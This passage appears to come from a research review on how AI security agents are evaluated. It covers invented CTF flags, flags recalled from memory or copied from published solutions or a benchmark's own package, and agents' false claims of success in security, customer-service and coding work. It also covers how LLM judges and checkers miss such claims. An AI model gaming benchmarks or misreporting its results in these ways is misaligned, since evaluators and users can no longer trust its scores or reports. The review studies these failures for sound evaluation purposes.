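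The rules probably miss many wrong flags, because each run gets only one label, based on how it ended. If an agent submits an invented flag in round 5 and then runs other commands until round 20, the run is labeled as out of rounds. The label for wrong flags can also include runs in which the agent wasn't guessing. In one transcript that Wei and colleagues reproduce, the agent deciphered a message correctly but submitted the flag with its prefix in lower case. The checker rejected it, and the agent succeeded later with the right capitals. If the run had ended at the first submission, the flag would have looked invented.

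*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 open-source penetration-testing agents on 22 web challenges, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the main model. More than 15 researchers spent four months reading over 1,500 logs. They call it "flag hallucination" when an agent submits a wrong flag and that ends the run.

Their table lists 28 combinations of agent and challenge in which this happened, about a tenth of the 286 possible. These involve six agents, one of which accounts for nine combinations, although elsewhere the paper counts eight affected agents. The share isn't comparable with Wei and colleagues' percentages, which are shares of failed runs.

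For most of these wrong flags, the agent had found a real string and mistaken it for the flag. The homepage of one challenge contained an encoded string that decoded to "{I'm_a_Script_Kiddie}", and several agents submitted it without checking whether it was related to the vulnerability. Agents still made this mistake when a stronger model replaced DeepSeek, one with Claude Opus 4.6 and another with GPT-5.2.

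Another agent, SickHackShark, had already worked out how to combine two flaws in a site. To test the attack, it sent the site a string containing a made-up flag. When the site displayed the string, the agent mistook the made-up flag for the real one, and the run ended one step short of a solution.

Whether such cases count as guessed answers depends on how strongly an observation must support an answer. The agents hadn't invented the strings, because they had seen them in real output. But their only evidence that each string was the flag was that it looked like one, and they could have checked where it came from.

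In other cases, the harness made the mistake. One harness searched everything the model wrote for text in the format of a flag. It found the placeholder "flag{...}" in the model's notes and ended the run. Another harness submitted a placeholder automatically. Someone who counted wrong submissions in the log would blame the model for both. Designers can prevent these errors by accepting flags only through a dedicated submission tool.

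### Where correct flags come from

Correct flags need checking too, because a verifier accepts a correct flag however the agent obtained it. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026), a study of CTF competitions for agents, reports that the organisers rejected two entries in 2024 and six in 2025. In a recurring pattern, a script carried out plausible steps of an attack, then printed a flag already written into its code. The judges could not tell whether the entrants had worked out the flag or copied it from a published solution.

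Such a script would also get past a check that searched only command output, because the flag does appear there. To tell where the flag came from, a reader has to find where it first appeared anywhere in the transcript and what the agent had done before that point.

Milner and colleagues automated this with a system called CTF-Abacus. They applied it to about 1,400 runs on 240 challenges, all in the D-CIPHER harness. It works in four steps:

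1. It merges the messages and commands of D-CIPHER's several models into one sequence in order of time.
2. It finds the first appearance of the flag and records its source, which can be the target's environment, an outside source such as a website, or the model's own reasoning.
3. An LLM judge looks for the first action that really exploited the target.
4. Fixed rules combine the source with the order of events. If the flag came from the target after an exploit, the run is a genuine solve. If it came from the target with no exploit before it, the label is "undemonstrated exploit".

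If a flag first appeared in the model's reasoning, people read the transcript and decided how the model had produced it. The table below combines the published shares and counts for all 1,056 recovered flags.

| First appearance | How the agent got the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | After an executed attack | 770 | 72.9% |
| Target | Exposed, with no attack shown | 151 | 14.3% |
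| Outside source | Looked up | 8 | 0.8% |
| Reasoning | Derived | 115 | 10.9% |
| Reasoning | Recalled from training | 9 | 0.9% |
| Reasoning | Leaked, guessed or unclear (one each) | 3 | 0.3% |

Milner and colleagues call 16.2% of the flags unsupported, meaning that they came from neither an executed attack nor a derivation. This figure is not a rate of cheating. Most of the unsupported flags were exposed, which can mean that the challenge is badly built, for example because its files contain the flag in plain text. But on some easy challenges, finding the flag in a file is the whole task, and the researchers acknowledge that even a human reviewer can't always tell these situations apart.

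Only one correct flag in 1,056 was a lucky guess, which is unsurprising because a guessed flag is unlikely to be correct. The agents may still have guessed often. CTF-Abacus assigns these labels only to recovered flags, and more than 300 runs recovered none, so any invented flags submitted in those runs wouldn't appear in the table. To measure guessing, researchers would have to trace every submission, including the wrong ones.

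The labels seem fairly reliable. Security researchers re-judged 92 of the cases without seeing the system's answers. They agreed with 93.5% of its "genuine solve" labels and 86.7% of its "undemonstrated exploit" labels.

The rules test only the order of events, so they can miss what caused the agent to get the flag. Koyalwar's agent that had a working attack but used an exposed credential to take the flag would probably get credit for a genuine solve, because the flag came from the target after an exploit.

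In two of the runs that Milner and colleagues describe, the test was broken but the run still counted as a success. In one, DeepSeek V4 Pro tried repeatedly to download the program it was meant to examine, but couldn't reach the server. It then stated that the challenge was "well-known" and produced the correct flag from memory. In the other, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the target website, so it found the organisers' published solution and copied the flag. In both runs, reporting that the target was down would have helped the evaluators most.

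Counting only executed attacks lowers every model's solve rate by roughly 17 to 23 percentage points and somewhat changes their ranking. This standard is too strict for some challenges because it excludes the 115 derived flags. If a challenge consists of a short encrypted message, a model that decrypts it in its reasoning has done what the designer asked. On one reverse-engineering challenge, all six models derived the flag in their reasoning.

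The share of unsupported flags depends much more on the challenges than on the model, ranging from 9% on CTFTiny to 31% on Cybench. But only five challenges exposed the flag to every model. Of the 196 challenges that at least one model solved, 40% were solved sometimes by an executed attack and sometimes by another route. Deleting bad challenges is therefore not enough to solve the problem.

### Why a keyword search fails

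Reconstructing a whole run is slow and requires an LLM judge, so Milner and colleagues tested a simpler method, a detector that found the command that first produced the flag and used keywords to decide whether that command looked like a shortcut. The detector's F1 score was 0.28. F1 combines precision (the share of the detector's alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of real cases it catches), and a perfect detector scores 1.

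The detector raised an alarm for 29.0% of the unsupported flags and 28.2% of the flags that followed an executed attack, so it did only slightly better than picking the same number of runs at random.

Keyword matching fails because the same command can be part of an honest solution or a shortcut. For example, agents often list the readable text inside a compiled program, which can reveal the clue an agent needs to start its analysis on one challenge and the flag itself on another. The detector therefore has to check what the agent had already done and what the command returned.

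Summaries of whole runs were little better. Milner and colleagues measured them by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Measures based on the mix of tools scored between 0.49 and 0.59, and the best single feature scored 0.62. On average, the differences are clear. For example, agents wrote a solving script in 36% of the recoveries with an executed attack and 12% of the unsupported ones. But many honest solves don't need a script, so a missing script is weak evidence about any one run.

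### Testing for memory

CTF-Abacus can identify a flag that a model recalls outright. A model that remembers the published method and carries it out is harder to detect, because the transcript shows a real attack. Researchers have looked for the influence of memory by changing the model's input or using challenges too new for it to remember.

Benkraouda and colleagues gave models only the description of each challenge and asked for the flag. Without the program or any tools, a model could hardly give the exact flag unless it had memorised it. Opus 4.7 reproduced two of the 27 picoCTF flags exactly (7.4%), while GPT-5 and Codex reproduced none. No model produced an exact flag for any of the 61 NYU challenges.

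They also counted partial matches, in which the answer shared at least four consecutive characters with the real flag. On picoCTF, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5 each had partial matches on 26% of the challenges and Codex on 19%. On the NYU challenges, the highest rate was 3%. Partial matches are weaker evidence of memorization, because a flag often refers to its challenge's subject and a model could get four characters right by guessing a likely word. The difference between the collections still suggests that the models had memorized more of picoCTF.

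In a second test, the researchers reran each model on the challenges it had solved, giving each challenge a new name or a reworded description. The program and the task stayed the same. The table shows the share that each model solved again.

| Model | picoCTF, new name | picoCTF, new description | NYU, new name | NYU, new description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 96% | 100% | 92% | 92% |
| Codex | 95% | 95% | 81% | 87% |
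| GPT-5 | 95% | 95% | 70% | 75% |

Benkraouda and colleagues conclude that the agents rely partly on such cues, but that most solves reflect real analysis. As with their rescue rates, they did not repeat the runs unchanged for comparison, so luck may explain some of the losses.

The pattern is also hard to explain mainly by memory, because the models recalled more picoCTF flags but the changes hurt them more on the NYU challenges. Ordinary variation is a plausible explanation, since results are probably less stable on harder tasks. A high score doesn't rule out memory either, because a model could still recognise the unchanged program.

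Lee and colleagues' CTFusion software enters agents in live competitions, before solutions are available online. All the agents share one team account, so they don't fill the scoreboard with extra teams. The software keeps their progress separate and sends the organisers only the first correct flag for each challenge. It checks later submissions itself, so one agent's success doesn't give another the answer.

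GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash competed in five events in July and August 2025. Each model ran in two harnesses, with up to three attempts per challenge. On average, the models solved 6.3% of the live challenges, compared with 14.4% of the NYU challenges, which date from 2017 to 2023.

Either memory or difficulty could explain the gap. CTFtime, a website that tracks competitions, assigns each event a weight that players use as a rough guide to difficulty. The average weight was 39.6 for the live events and 31.6 for the NYU events, so the live challenges may well have been harder. Lee and colleagues say they can't separate the two explanations.

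The researchers tried to isolate the role of memory by telling two of the models not to use "any pre-trained knowledge" about the NYU challenges. The two models' combined solves fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. The researchers attribute much of the drop to memorised solutions, but the instruction could also have discouraged the models from using the general security knowledge they need to solve a challenge without recalling its answer. Chance may also have contributed, since the difference is only 14 solves.

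The evidence is much clearer for solutions that agents looked up. When Lee and colleagues gave D-CIPHER a web-search tool, its average solve rate on the NYU challenges rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. In the logs, they found 63 cases where the agent copied a flag from an outside source and eight where it used a published solution. One agent installed the benchmark's own software package, which contained all the flags, and printed the one it needed.

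These percentages correspond to 68 solves without search and 130 with it, across three models and 180 challenges. If each of the 71 cases accounts for one solve, the agents with search solved only 59 challenges without copying or using a published solution, so search may have added no genuine solves. The prompt partly encouraged agents to use published solutions, because it required them to begin with a web search and its example plan suggested looking for "techniques and solutions".

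A flag copied from a published solution doesn't show that the agent could break the target. Copying is still different from guessing, because the agent has good reason to think the flag is correct. Live competitions remove most of this problem, but an agent can still find a flag that the organisers accidentally exposed.

### Making a guess cost something

Most scoring rules give an agent no reason to hold back a guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that awards one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Under that rule, a model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. The paper argues that optimising models for such tests encourages them to guess.

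CTF scoring has the same structure, because a wrong flag and no flag both score zero. The argument is theoretical, though, and doesn't show how much of the guessing in security tasks comes from this incentive. A random flag is so hard to guess that the expected gain from trying is almost nothing, even with no penalty for a wrong answer.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated threshold, t. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected score is:

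expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is zero when p equals t and positive only when p is higher, so answering is worthwhile only above the threshold. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An agent that is 90% sure has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 if it answers. At 50%, the expected score is −1, and for a blind guess among ten answers it is −2.6.

In the invented shop challenge from the start, this rule would give the solved run one point, the abandoned run zero and the run with the made-up flag −3. An agent that has read the flag from the administrator's page is almost certain of it, so the penalty hardly affects an honest solver. The run that falsely reported administrator access would still score zero, because it submitted no flag.

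The penalty makes stopping more attractive than submitting a doubtful answer, so an agent that already tends to quit early might quit more often. It also penalises a capitalisation error as heavily as an invented flag. Designers can reduce near misses by stating the exact format or ignoring capitalisation.

A limit on submissions is simpler. If there are n equally likely answers and the agent gets k different tries, blind guessing succeeds with probability k/n. The 999 submissions that McFadyen and colleagues allowed would give an agent about a 10% chance of guessing a four-digit code, but almost no chance of guessing a long random flag. A strict limit therefore matters most for short answers. For flags, a limit of one would have failed Wei and colleagues' agent after its lower-case error, but would barely change the odds for an agent that invents flags. Recording every submission is more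 useful for flags because researchers can then count the guesses.

Harnesses can also generate new random flags, as *ExploitGym* does, so that recalled or published flags no longer work. This makes memory easier to study, since a submission that matches an old published flag shows where the agent got it. But an agent can still read a new flag from an exposed file, and random flags would have caught at most 17 of the 171 unsupported flags in Milner and colleagues' data, not counting the lucky guess and the two leaked or unclear cases.

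Decoys could help with exposed flags. A designer might put one string in a file that anyone can read and a different one behind the vulnerability. The submitted string would then show which place the agent had reached, so nobody would have to read the transcript to find out. The string on the homepage in Peng and colleagues' test similarly identified agents that submitted the first thing that looked like a flag.

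A decoy is a fair test only if the agent has some way to recognise it. If two strings look equally genuine and the task doesn't specify where the flag is, it is reasonable for the agent to submit the first one it finds. But if the instructions state that only the administrator can see the flag, an agent that submits a string from a public page has ignored that evidence.

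## Comparing what agents claim with what happened

A program can check a submitted flag immediately, but agents make most of their other claims in prose, such as that they have gained administrator access or fixed a bug. To measure how often these claims are false, researchers need both the claim and an independent record of the outcome for the same run. Security studies seldom publish both, so most measured rates of false claims come from studies of customer service and ordinary programming.

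### Two rates that are easy to confuse

Suppose an agent makes 200 runs and succeeds in 120 of them. It reports success in all 120, but also in 36 of the 80 runs that failed.

| | Claimed success | Admitted failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Failed | 36 | 44 | 80 |
| Total | 156 | 44 | 200 |

The agent falsely claimed success in 36 of its 80 failures, or 45%. Those 36 cases make up 23% of its 156 claims of success. The 45% is useful to a developer studying how the agent behaves when it fails, and the 23% to a user deciding whether to believe a claim of success.

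The share of claims that are false also depends on how often the agent succeeds. If s is the solve rate and f is the share of failures in which the agent claims success, then:

share of success claims that are false = f(1 − s) / (f(1 − s) + s)

The formula assumes that the agent reports all its successes. With s = 0.6 and f = 0.45, it gives the 23% above. If the same agent attempted harder tasks and solved only 20 of 200, with f still at 0.45, it would make 81 false claims and 20 true ones, so 80% of its claims would be false. The share of false claims on easy tasks is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust the agent on hard ones.

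### How a verifier settles a claim

The verifiers in *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* ignore the agent's claims and inspect the kernel. For a task that requires reading kernel memory, the verifier places new random values there at every boot. The agent has to report one of them, so an answer memorised from a published exploit fails. For the Windows tasks, the verifier picks a new memory location and a new value each time. A debugger on a second virtual machine then checks whether the value is at that location. The agent's attack program runs without special privileges and cannot alter the check.

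The researchers also tested the Linux verifiers themselves. They wrote 108 cases and ran each three times from a fresh start.

| Submission | Cases | Executions | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working exploit | 4 | 12 | Accept |
| Program that does nothing | 20 | 60 | Reject |
| Program that only prints a false success | 20 | 60 | Reject |
| Program that only triggers the bug | 20 | 60 | Reject |
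| Wrong target or value | 2 | 6 | Reject |
| Correct answer from before a reboot | 2 | 6 | Reject |
| Build failure, timeout or other fault | 40 | 120 | Record no success |

All 324 executions gave the correct verdict. The 60 printed successes matter most here because they are the simplest false claims. The test provides less evidence about wrongful rejections, since it included only four working exploits. The researchers did not run an equivalent test on the Windows verifier.

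Many other benchmarks accept a crash as proof. They compile the target with a sanitizer, a set of extra checks that stops the program and prints a report when it misuses memory. The report is good evidence that a memory error occurred, but not that an attacker could use it. In the kernel study, 119 of the 495 runs without a reference proof of concept crashed the kernel or triggered a sanitizer report, but only 37 produced the required effect, so an agent that saw the kernel crash and reported a working exploit would usually have been wrong.

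A crash may also come from a different bug. A simple control is to run the same input on the repaired version of the program. If the supposed sign of the vulnerability still appears, it can't be evidence of the bug that the repair removed. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026) applied this control to 30 proofs of concept from research systems that use language models to validate vulnerabilities. Seventeen of the scripts printed a message that they had triggered the vulnerability, but in 11 of those, the sign also appeared on the repaired version.

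By this test, 11 of the 17 success messages (65%) were false, although with so few messages the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 83%. Of the 30 scripts, 20 failed the test, and 11 of those (55%) still printed the message. Four of the ten scripts that did show the right vulnerability never printed it. These are the closest figures to a false-claim rate on security work, but they describe messages printed by scripts, and an agent's final report might be more or less accurate.

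Verifiers for web attacks can plant a secret and check whether the agent submits it. In *Ulysses* (2026), the verifier runs on a different machine from the agent and holds secrets such as the contents of a planted file. Its only response to the agent is whether the submitted evidence matches. As with a flag check, a correct secret doesn't prove how the agent got it.

A verifier can also be wrong, so it needs auditing. For *MOSAIC-Bench* (2026), researchers took 100 cases that their verifier had marked as vulnerable and repeated each attack by hand on a fresh copy of the software. All 100 vulnerabilities were real. It is therefore unlikely that more than about 3% of the verifier's positive verdicts are wrong, at least for the five common types of weakness in the sample. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a less laborious method, which inserts known defects into a verifier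 and checks whether automatic tests detect them. The tests detected all seven kinds of defect. One of the tests would also have caught a real scoring defect in a benchmark with retail and airline tasks, which the benchmark's maintainers had since repaired.

### When there is no flag to find

Wiz Research and Irregular saw more false alarms and exaggerated findings from agents that lacked an unambiguous goal, such as finding a flag. These agents also had trouble telling meaningful access from noise. The researchers suggest that a flag also keeps an agent working, since partial progress doesn't count as success. If so, lacking such a goal could make an agent both stop too early and claim too much.

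The observation is plausible, but the researchers don't quantify it. All ten of their challenges had flags, even in the version where agents had to choose their own targets across a large domain. The one published case without a flag was an investigation of a real security incident. The agent made about 500 tool calls without a successful attack, and the researchers give no count of false findings. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the challenges and describe their work as a snapshot of mid to late 2025. A controlled test would give the same agents the same websites with and without a flag, then have people check every finding.

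*ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked whether evidence supported agents' final reports. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, tested a deliberately vulnerable online shop in 450 runs. In half the runs, software between the agent and the shop altered some of the shop's replies to hide evidence of a flaw. The flaw remained, and the agent could still confirm it in at least one other way.

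The shop was vulnerable in every run, so an agent that reported the flaw would have been right even without evidence. Comparing claims with outcomes would have missed these unsupported claims. Chen and colleagues counted a run as properly verified only if the agent had obtained the evidence, reported the flaw and made a claim that the transcript supported. With unaltered replies, 44% to 84% of runs met this standard, depending on the flaw.

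For one type of database flaw, the altered replies reduced the rate from 44% to zero. The agents took a median of 14 extra actions, nine of them repeats, but none recovered the proof. The researchers then repeated part of the test with twice the time limit. With normal replies, 16 of 18 reports claimed a flaw of this type, but with altered replies none clearly did and four were uncertain.

These agents did not invent a finding when the proof was missing, which counts against the idea that agents will always claim success if nobody checks. But the test was small and covered only one type of flaw, and the instructions specified what the agents had to verify. The shop's owner would also have received a report that missed a real vulnerability.

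### False success in customer service and personal apps

The largest study of false success covers customer service rather than security. Advani analysed 9,876 runs by eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Advani used a program to compare the final state of the database with the one the task required, and word patterns in the agent's closing message to detect claims of success. The last column below is calculated from the published counts, assuming that agents reported all their successes.

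| Domain | Failed runs | False successes, as a share of failures | False claims, as a share of success claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 of 1,797 | 45% | 11% |
| Retail | 895 of 4,029 | 47% | 12% |
| Telecom | 442 of 4,050 | 3% | 0.4% |

The agents succeeded in most runs, so even in the airline and retail tasks only about one success claim in nine was false. GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failed runs, while Qwen3-Max-Thinking did so in 79%. The Qwen model often reasoned in writing that an action must have worked, without checking whether it had.

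In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check the state of the system, so an agent that falsely announced a repair would hear that the problem was still there. This may explain the low rate, but Advani treats it as a hypothesis because only the telecom domain worked this way, and it also differed from the others in other ways.

A second set of 1,879 failed runs covered personal apps for tasks such as email, payments and music. These agents wrote code and recorded "success" or "fail" in a database when they finished. They recorded "success" in 75.8% of the failed runs for which they recorded a result. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, all released in 2023 or 2024. Current agents may do much better or fail differently.

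Agents falsely claimed success in 88% of their failures on easy app tasks and 70% of their failures on the hardest ones. On the easy tasks, agents that falsely claimed success had typically made fewer calls to the apps than those that admitted failure. The rate of false claims was also higher on tasks that mostly involved reading information than on those that required placing an order or making a payment. Advani suggests that failure is harder to hide when the task requires a visible change. If the same is true in security, agents should falsely claim to have reviewed code for flaws more often than they falsely claim to have taken control of a machine, though nobody seems to have tested this.

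### False claims in programming reports

Newer evidence comes from programming, which is closer to security work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports that agents had written for real developers. In 37% of them, at least one claim was false or went beyond what the agent's records supported.

This figure is not a rate of false success, because a report can describe a working repair and still give the wrong number of files. A long report also has more chances to contain an error than a one-line closing message. In a separate collection of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after users challenged them, 69% overstated what the work had achieved.

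Agents that overstated their results had often done real work. In one case, an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded to the wrong copy of the project, so the user's request was still unfinished. A reader who saw only the passing tests would probably have believed the report. A similar mistake in security would be to fix one copy of a vulnerable function and report that the program is safe.

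Admissions of failure seem to be much more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which had coding agents build other agents, found nine final reports that the record did not support, and all nine claimed completion. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a file that differed from every version it had run. In another 21 reports, the agents admitted partial completion or failure, and the record contradicted none of these reports. A reviewer with limited time should therefore start with the claims of success.

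### Why LLM judges missed false successes

A common way to monitor agents is to have an LLM judge read each transcript and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on customer-service runs that were either true or false successes. Across five different prompts, the best result was an AUROC of 0.64, where 0.5 is chance.

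The judges tended to rate a run as more complete when its closing message claimed success than when it admitted failure, regardless of what had happened. But removing the closing message raised Sonnet 4.5's score as a judge only from 0.58 to 0.64. Giving it the full task specification, which the agent had not seen, produced a score of 0.63. Neither trust in the closing message nor the lack of a specification fully explains the judge's errors.

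The judges did no better on the personal-app runs, where they saw only a list of the agent's calls to the apps. The best score was 0.54. Advani attributes this to the judges treating long, complex sequences of calls as a sign of success.

Simple text classifiers did much better. They learn from labelled examples which words or calls tend to appear in false successes. On customer-service tasks not in the training data, they scored about 0.83. A person reviewing the 10% of runs that the classifier rated most suspicious would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best judge. Half of the reviewed runs would be false alarms.

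A classifier reached 0.95 on the personal-app runs, but the data contained only false successes and admitted failures, so the score doesn't show whether the classifier can distinguish false successes from real ones. The agent's own "success" or "fail" entry already separates false successes from admitted failures perfectly.

The classifiers also depend on the vocabulary of their training data. One trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, scored about 0.69. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised the score to 0.79–0.83. Security targets vary more than airline bookings, so a classifier for penetration tests would probably need new labels often, and someone would have to verify the outcomes to produce them. When Advani rewrote admissions of failure in a confident style, both classifiers and judges changed their verdicts in roughly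 20–25% of cases.

### A judge that has to quote its evidence

Benkraouda and colleagues built a judge for reverse engineering that seems far more reliable. It assesses an agent's understanding without seeing the outcome, using a short description of the solution and the agent's actual commands and their output. For every stage of understanding it credits, the judge must cite a step in the transcript and quote from it.

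An expert with eight years of experience labelled the same stages in 15 runs and agreed with the judge on 53 of 60 decisions (88.3%). The judge was stricter than the expert in six of the seven disagreements, and being too strict is better than being too lenient when detecting unsupported claims. But the sample is small, four of the disagreements came from a single run, and the expert was also one of the researchers. The agreement rate also isn't adjusted for agreement by chance.

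Hiding the outcome from Advani's judges and requiring quotations might not fix them, because they answer a different kind of question. Benkraouda and colleagues ask whether the agent showed that it understood something, and the evidence for this is usually in the transcript. Advani asked whether a database had ended up in the right state, which may depend on one wrong detail among many correct actions. In reverse engineering, the equivalent question is whether the flag is correct, and software checks that with fixed rules, without consulting the judge.

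The samples differed too. About half of Advani's test set consisted of false successes, which are failures that look like successes. Benkraouda and colleagues sampled runs at random within groups covering different models and outcomes, so many of the decisions may have been easy. The AUROC of 0.65 and the agreement of 88% also measure different things and are not on the same scale.

Advani partly tested some of these design features. The judges improved only slightly without the closing message, and the full specification didn't help, so hiding the outcome and supplying a solution are probably not enough by themselves. Advani did not test requiring judges to quote evidence, which is the most promising of the differences because the judge must find a particular command or output that supports the claim.

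Yang and colleagues provide some support for this idea with a much newer model, GPT-6 Astra. They gave it the full record of agents' work and asked it to find false or unsupported claims in the agents' reports. With a single plain question, it caught 60% of them. Their detector, FaithDetector, uses the same model but checks each claim against the record, cites evidence and looks for known kinds of misreporting. It caught 87%. Its macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims, was 93%, compared with 80% for the plain question.

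These results can't be compared directly with Advani's AUROC figures. Yang and colleagues left out claims they could not confirm or refute from the record, so the evidence needed for a correct verdict was always available. They also designed the detector around their own categories of misreporting, so some of its advantage may come from applying the same standards as their annotators. Even so, a current model with a plain prompt found most of the false claims, which suggests that not every judge performs as poorly as Advani's older ones.

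If FaithDetector did as well on the 156 success claims in the example above, it would catch about 31 of the 36 false ones and wrongly reject about three of the 120 true ones. The share of false claims among those remaining would fall from 23% to about 4%. However, no one has published a test of FaithDetector on security reports.

### The missing rate for security tasks

There is no known measured rate of false success claims by current agents on security tasks, in research papers or in the system cards that developers publish with new models. System cards can run to hundreds of pages, so one may contain a figure that has gone unnoticed.

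The cards cover honesty and hacking ability, but apparently as separate subjects. Anthropic lists four tests of Claude Sonnet 5's cyber capabilities, including CyberGym and ExploitBench, which measure whether the model can find or exploit bugs. Elsewhere, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often follows operators' instructions to lie, which is a different problem from falsely reporting success without being told to.

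The closest available figures are for summaries of programming work, not security tasks. According to Digital Applied (2026), a vendor that reviewed Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. If the figures are right, newer models may be much more honest about their code. However, this second-hand account doesn't explain how the cases were chosen, and a test designed to elicit dishonesty would give a higher rate than everyday use.

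Some research papers come close to filling this gap, but none does. Shi and colleagues saw agents claim repairs they had not verified, but didn't count how often this happened. *Automation-Exploit* (2026) reports false-positive rates from 0% to 50% for one attack system on eight practice targets. It describes these false positives as hallucinations in what the system generated, which differ from a final report that claims a failed attack succeeded. Because the rates vary so widely, a figure from a single target could also be misleading.

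Comparing claims with outcomes is difficult partly because someone has to check every claim. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a study of eight models on coding tasks, does not estimate how often agents falsely say they have verified their work, because most of those statements remain unaudited. The comparison is easier with CTF benchmarks, which already store the final message and the verifier's result for each run. A researcher could calculate both rates by labelling the messages in existing logs.

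### Adding a separate checker

One way to catch agents misreporting their work is to have something else check it. *Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) used a separate judge agent in simulated attacks on a company network. After each step, the judge checked the output against written criteria to decide whether the agent had met them. The judge ran on the same model as the agent it was checking.

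The judge made agents produce evidence. In one run, it rejected repeated claims of progress on a single step, which took nine attempts. But it also rejected some steps that the agent had completed and accepted others on weak evidence. The researchers found that partial output could mislead the judge as well as the agent. Because both were copies of the same model, they may well miss the same errors, though the study didn't test a judge based on a different model for comparison.

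A correct verdict doesn't help if the agent ignores it. In several runs, the judge ruled that the agent had failed to obtain an administrator's credentials, and the agent carried on as though it had them. One agent reused an old password on a new machine, where it didn't work, and the run failed. A harness could prevent this by blocking each step until the judge has accepted the steps it depends on.

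Such a rule would sometimes block a successful attack. Another agent completed 19 of the 20 steps in its own plan, all but obtaining the credentials, and still read the protected file by a different route. The judge was right that the credentials were missing, but a harness that required them would have stopped the agent before it reached the goal. Enforcing a check on the final result is safer than enforcing one on every step of a plan.

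A program can do that check when it can observe the result. In Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues' *AXE* (2026), agents try to confirm suspected vulnerabilities in web applications. After each attempt, an external program tests whether the attack had a real effect, such as changing a database or reading a private file, so the agent's opinion of its own success doesn't affect the score. The agent uses the test result to plan its next attempt.

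AXE confirmed 12 of 40 vulnerabilities within five attempts, while a single agent with the same information confirmed seven. Both used the external check, so the difference doesn't show what the check contributed. The researchers also say that a person should still review any unconfirmed vulnerability, which avoids falsely claiming that software is safe because an attack failed.

Neither study compares the same agents with and without a checker, and no such comparison on security tasks has been found. Researchers would need to measure how many false claims the checker stops, how many true ones it rejects and how much it adds to the cost. They would also need to specify whether the agent or the harness starts the check. Sonnet 4.6 solved ten Linux kernel tasks only in Claude Code. In OpenCode, it had the same verifier and ran 160 attack programs on those tasks, but it reached the final check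 on only five of them. A harness that runs the check whenever an agent says it has finished would not depend on the agent to start it.

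## Evidence from real attacks, penetration tests and bug reports

Real targets usually have no verifier to check an agent's claim that it has finished, so the client, criminal or software maintainer who receives the claim has to find out whether it is true. The best counts of such claims come from a test on a live university network, where researchers saw everything the participants submitted. Accounts of real attacks and complaints from maintainers show the problems that false claims cause, but give little idea of how common false claims are.

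### Findings on a live network

Lin and colleagues built a harness called ARTEMIS for their comparison of agents with professional testers. A supervising model assigns tasks to other models, and a triage module is supposed to reject findings that are irrelevant or that it can't reproduce. The researchers ran ARTEMIS once with GPT-5 alone and once with a mixture of models, and tested several existing harnesses. The counts of invalid findings below are calculated from the published percentages.

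| Participant | Findings | Invalid | Share invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 2 | 18% |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 5 | 45% |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| All five agents | 41 | 14 | 34% |
| Ten professionals | 71 | 2 | 3% |

The gap between the agents and the professionals is too large to be luck, but the differences among the agents could easily be, because one finding changes Codex's figure by 14 percentage points. The table shows no sign that the triage module helped. With GPT-5, 5 of 11 findings were invalid in ARTEMIS, compared with 4 of 12 in the two simpler harnesses. However, ARTEMIS looked for more complex flaws, which are probably easier to get wrong.

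The 34% is the share of claims that were false. Nobody can calculate how often the agents claimed success when they had failed, because nobody knows how many flaws they missed. Invalid findings also include more than false claims of success. For example, an agent may report a server's reply accurately but wrongly conclude that it reveals a weakness.

The scoring did little to discourage false findings. Each valid finding earned points for technical difficulty, plus 1 to 8 points for severity, and the published formula subtracts nothing for an invalid one. But it does take off a fifth of the points for exploit difficulty if a participant confirmed a flaw without exploiting it.

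Under these rules, ARTEMIS with mixed models came second, and ARTEMIS with GPT-5 beat five of the ten professionals. If the rules had deducted five points, the severity value of a serious flaw, for each invalid finding, the mixed-model version would have come fourth and the GPT-5 version would have beaten only two professionals. A client who has to investigate every finding might prefer that ranking.

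Codex and CyAgent also stopped too soon in this test. Codex signalled that it was finished in under 20 minutes, and CyAgent in just under two hours. The researchers had asked the professionals to work for at least ten hours, and the professionals submitted findings throughout. They found 49 different vulnerabilities, most of which only one or two people discovered. Codex had four valid findings, so it stopped with many vulnerabilities still to find.

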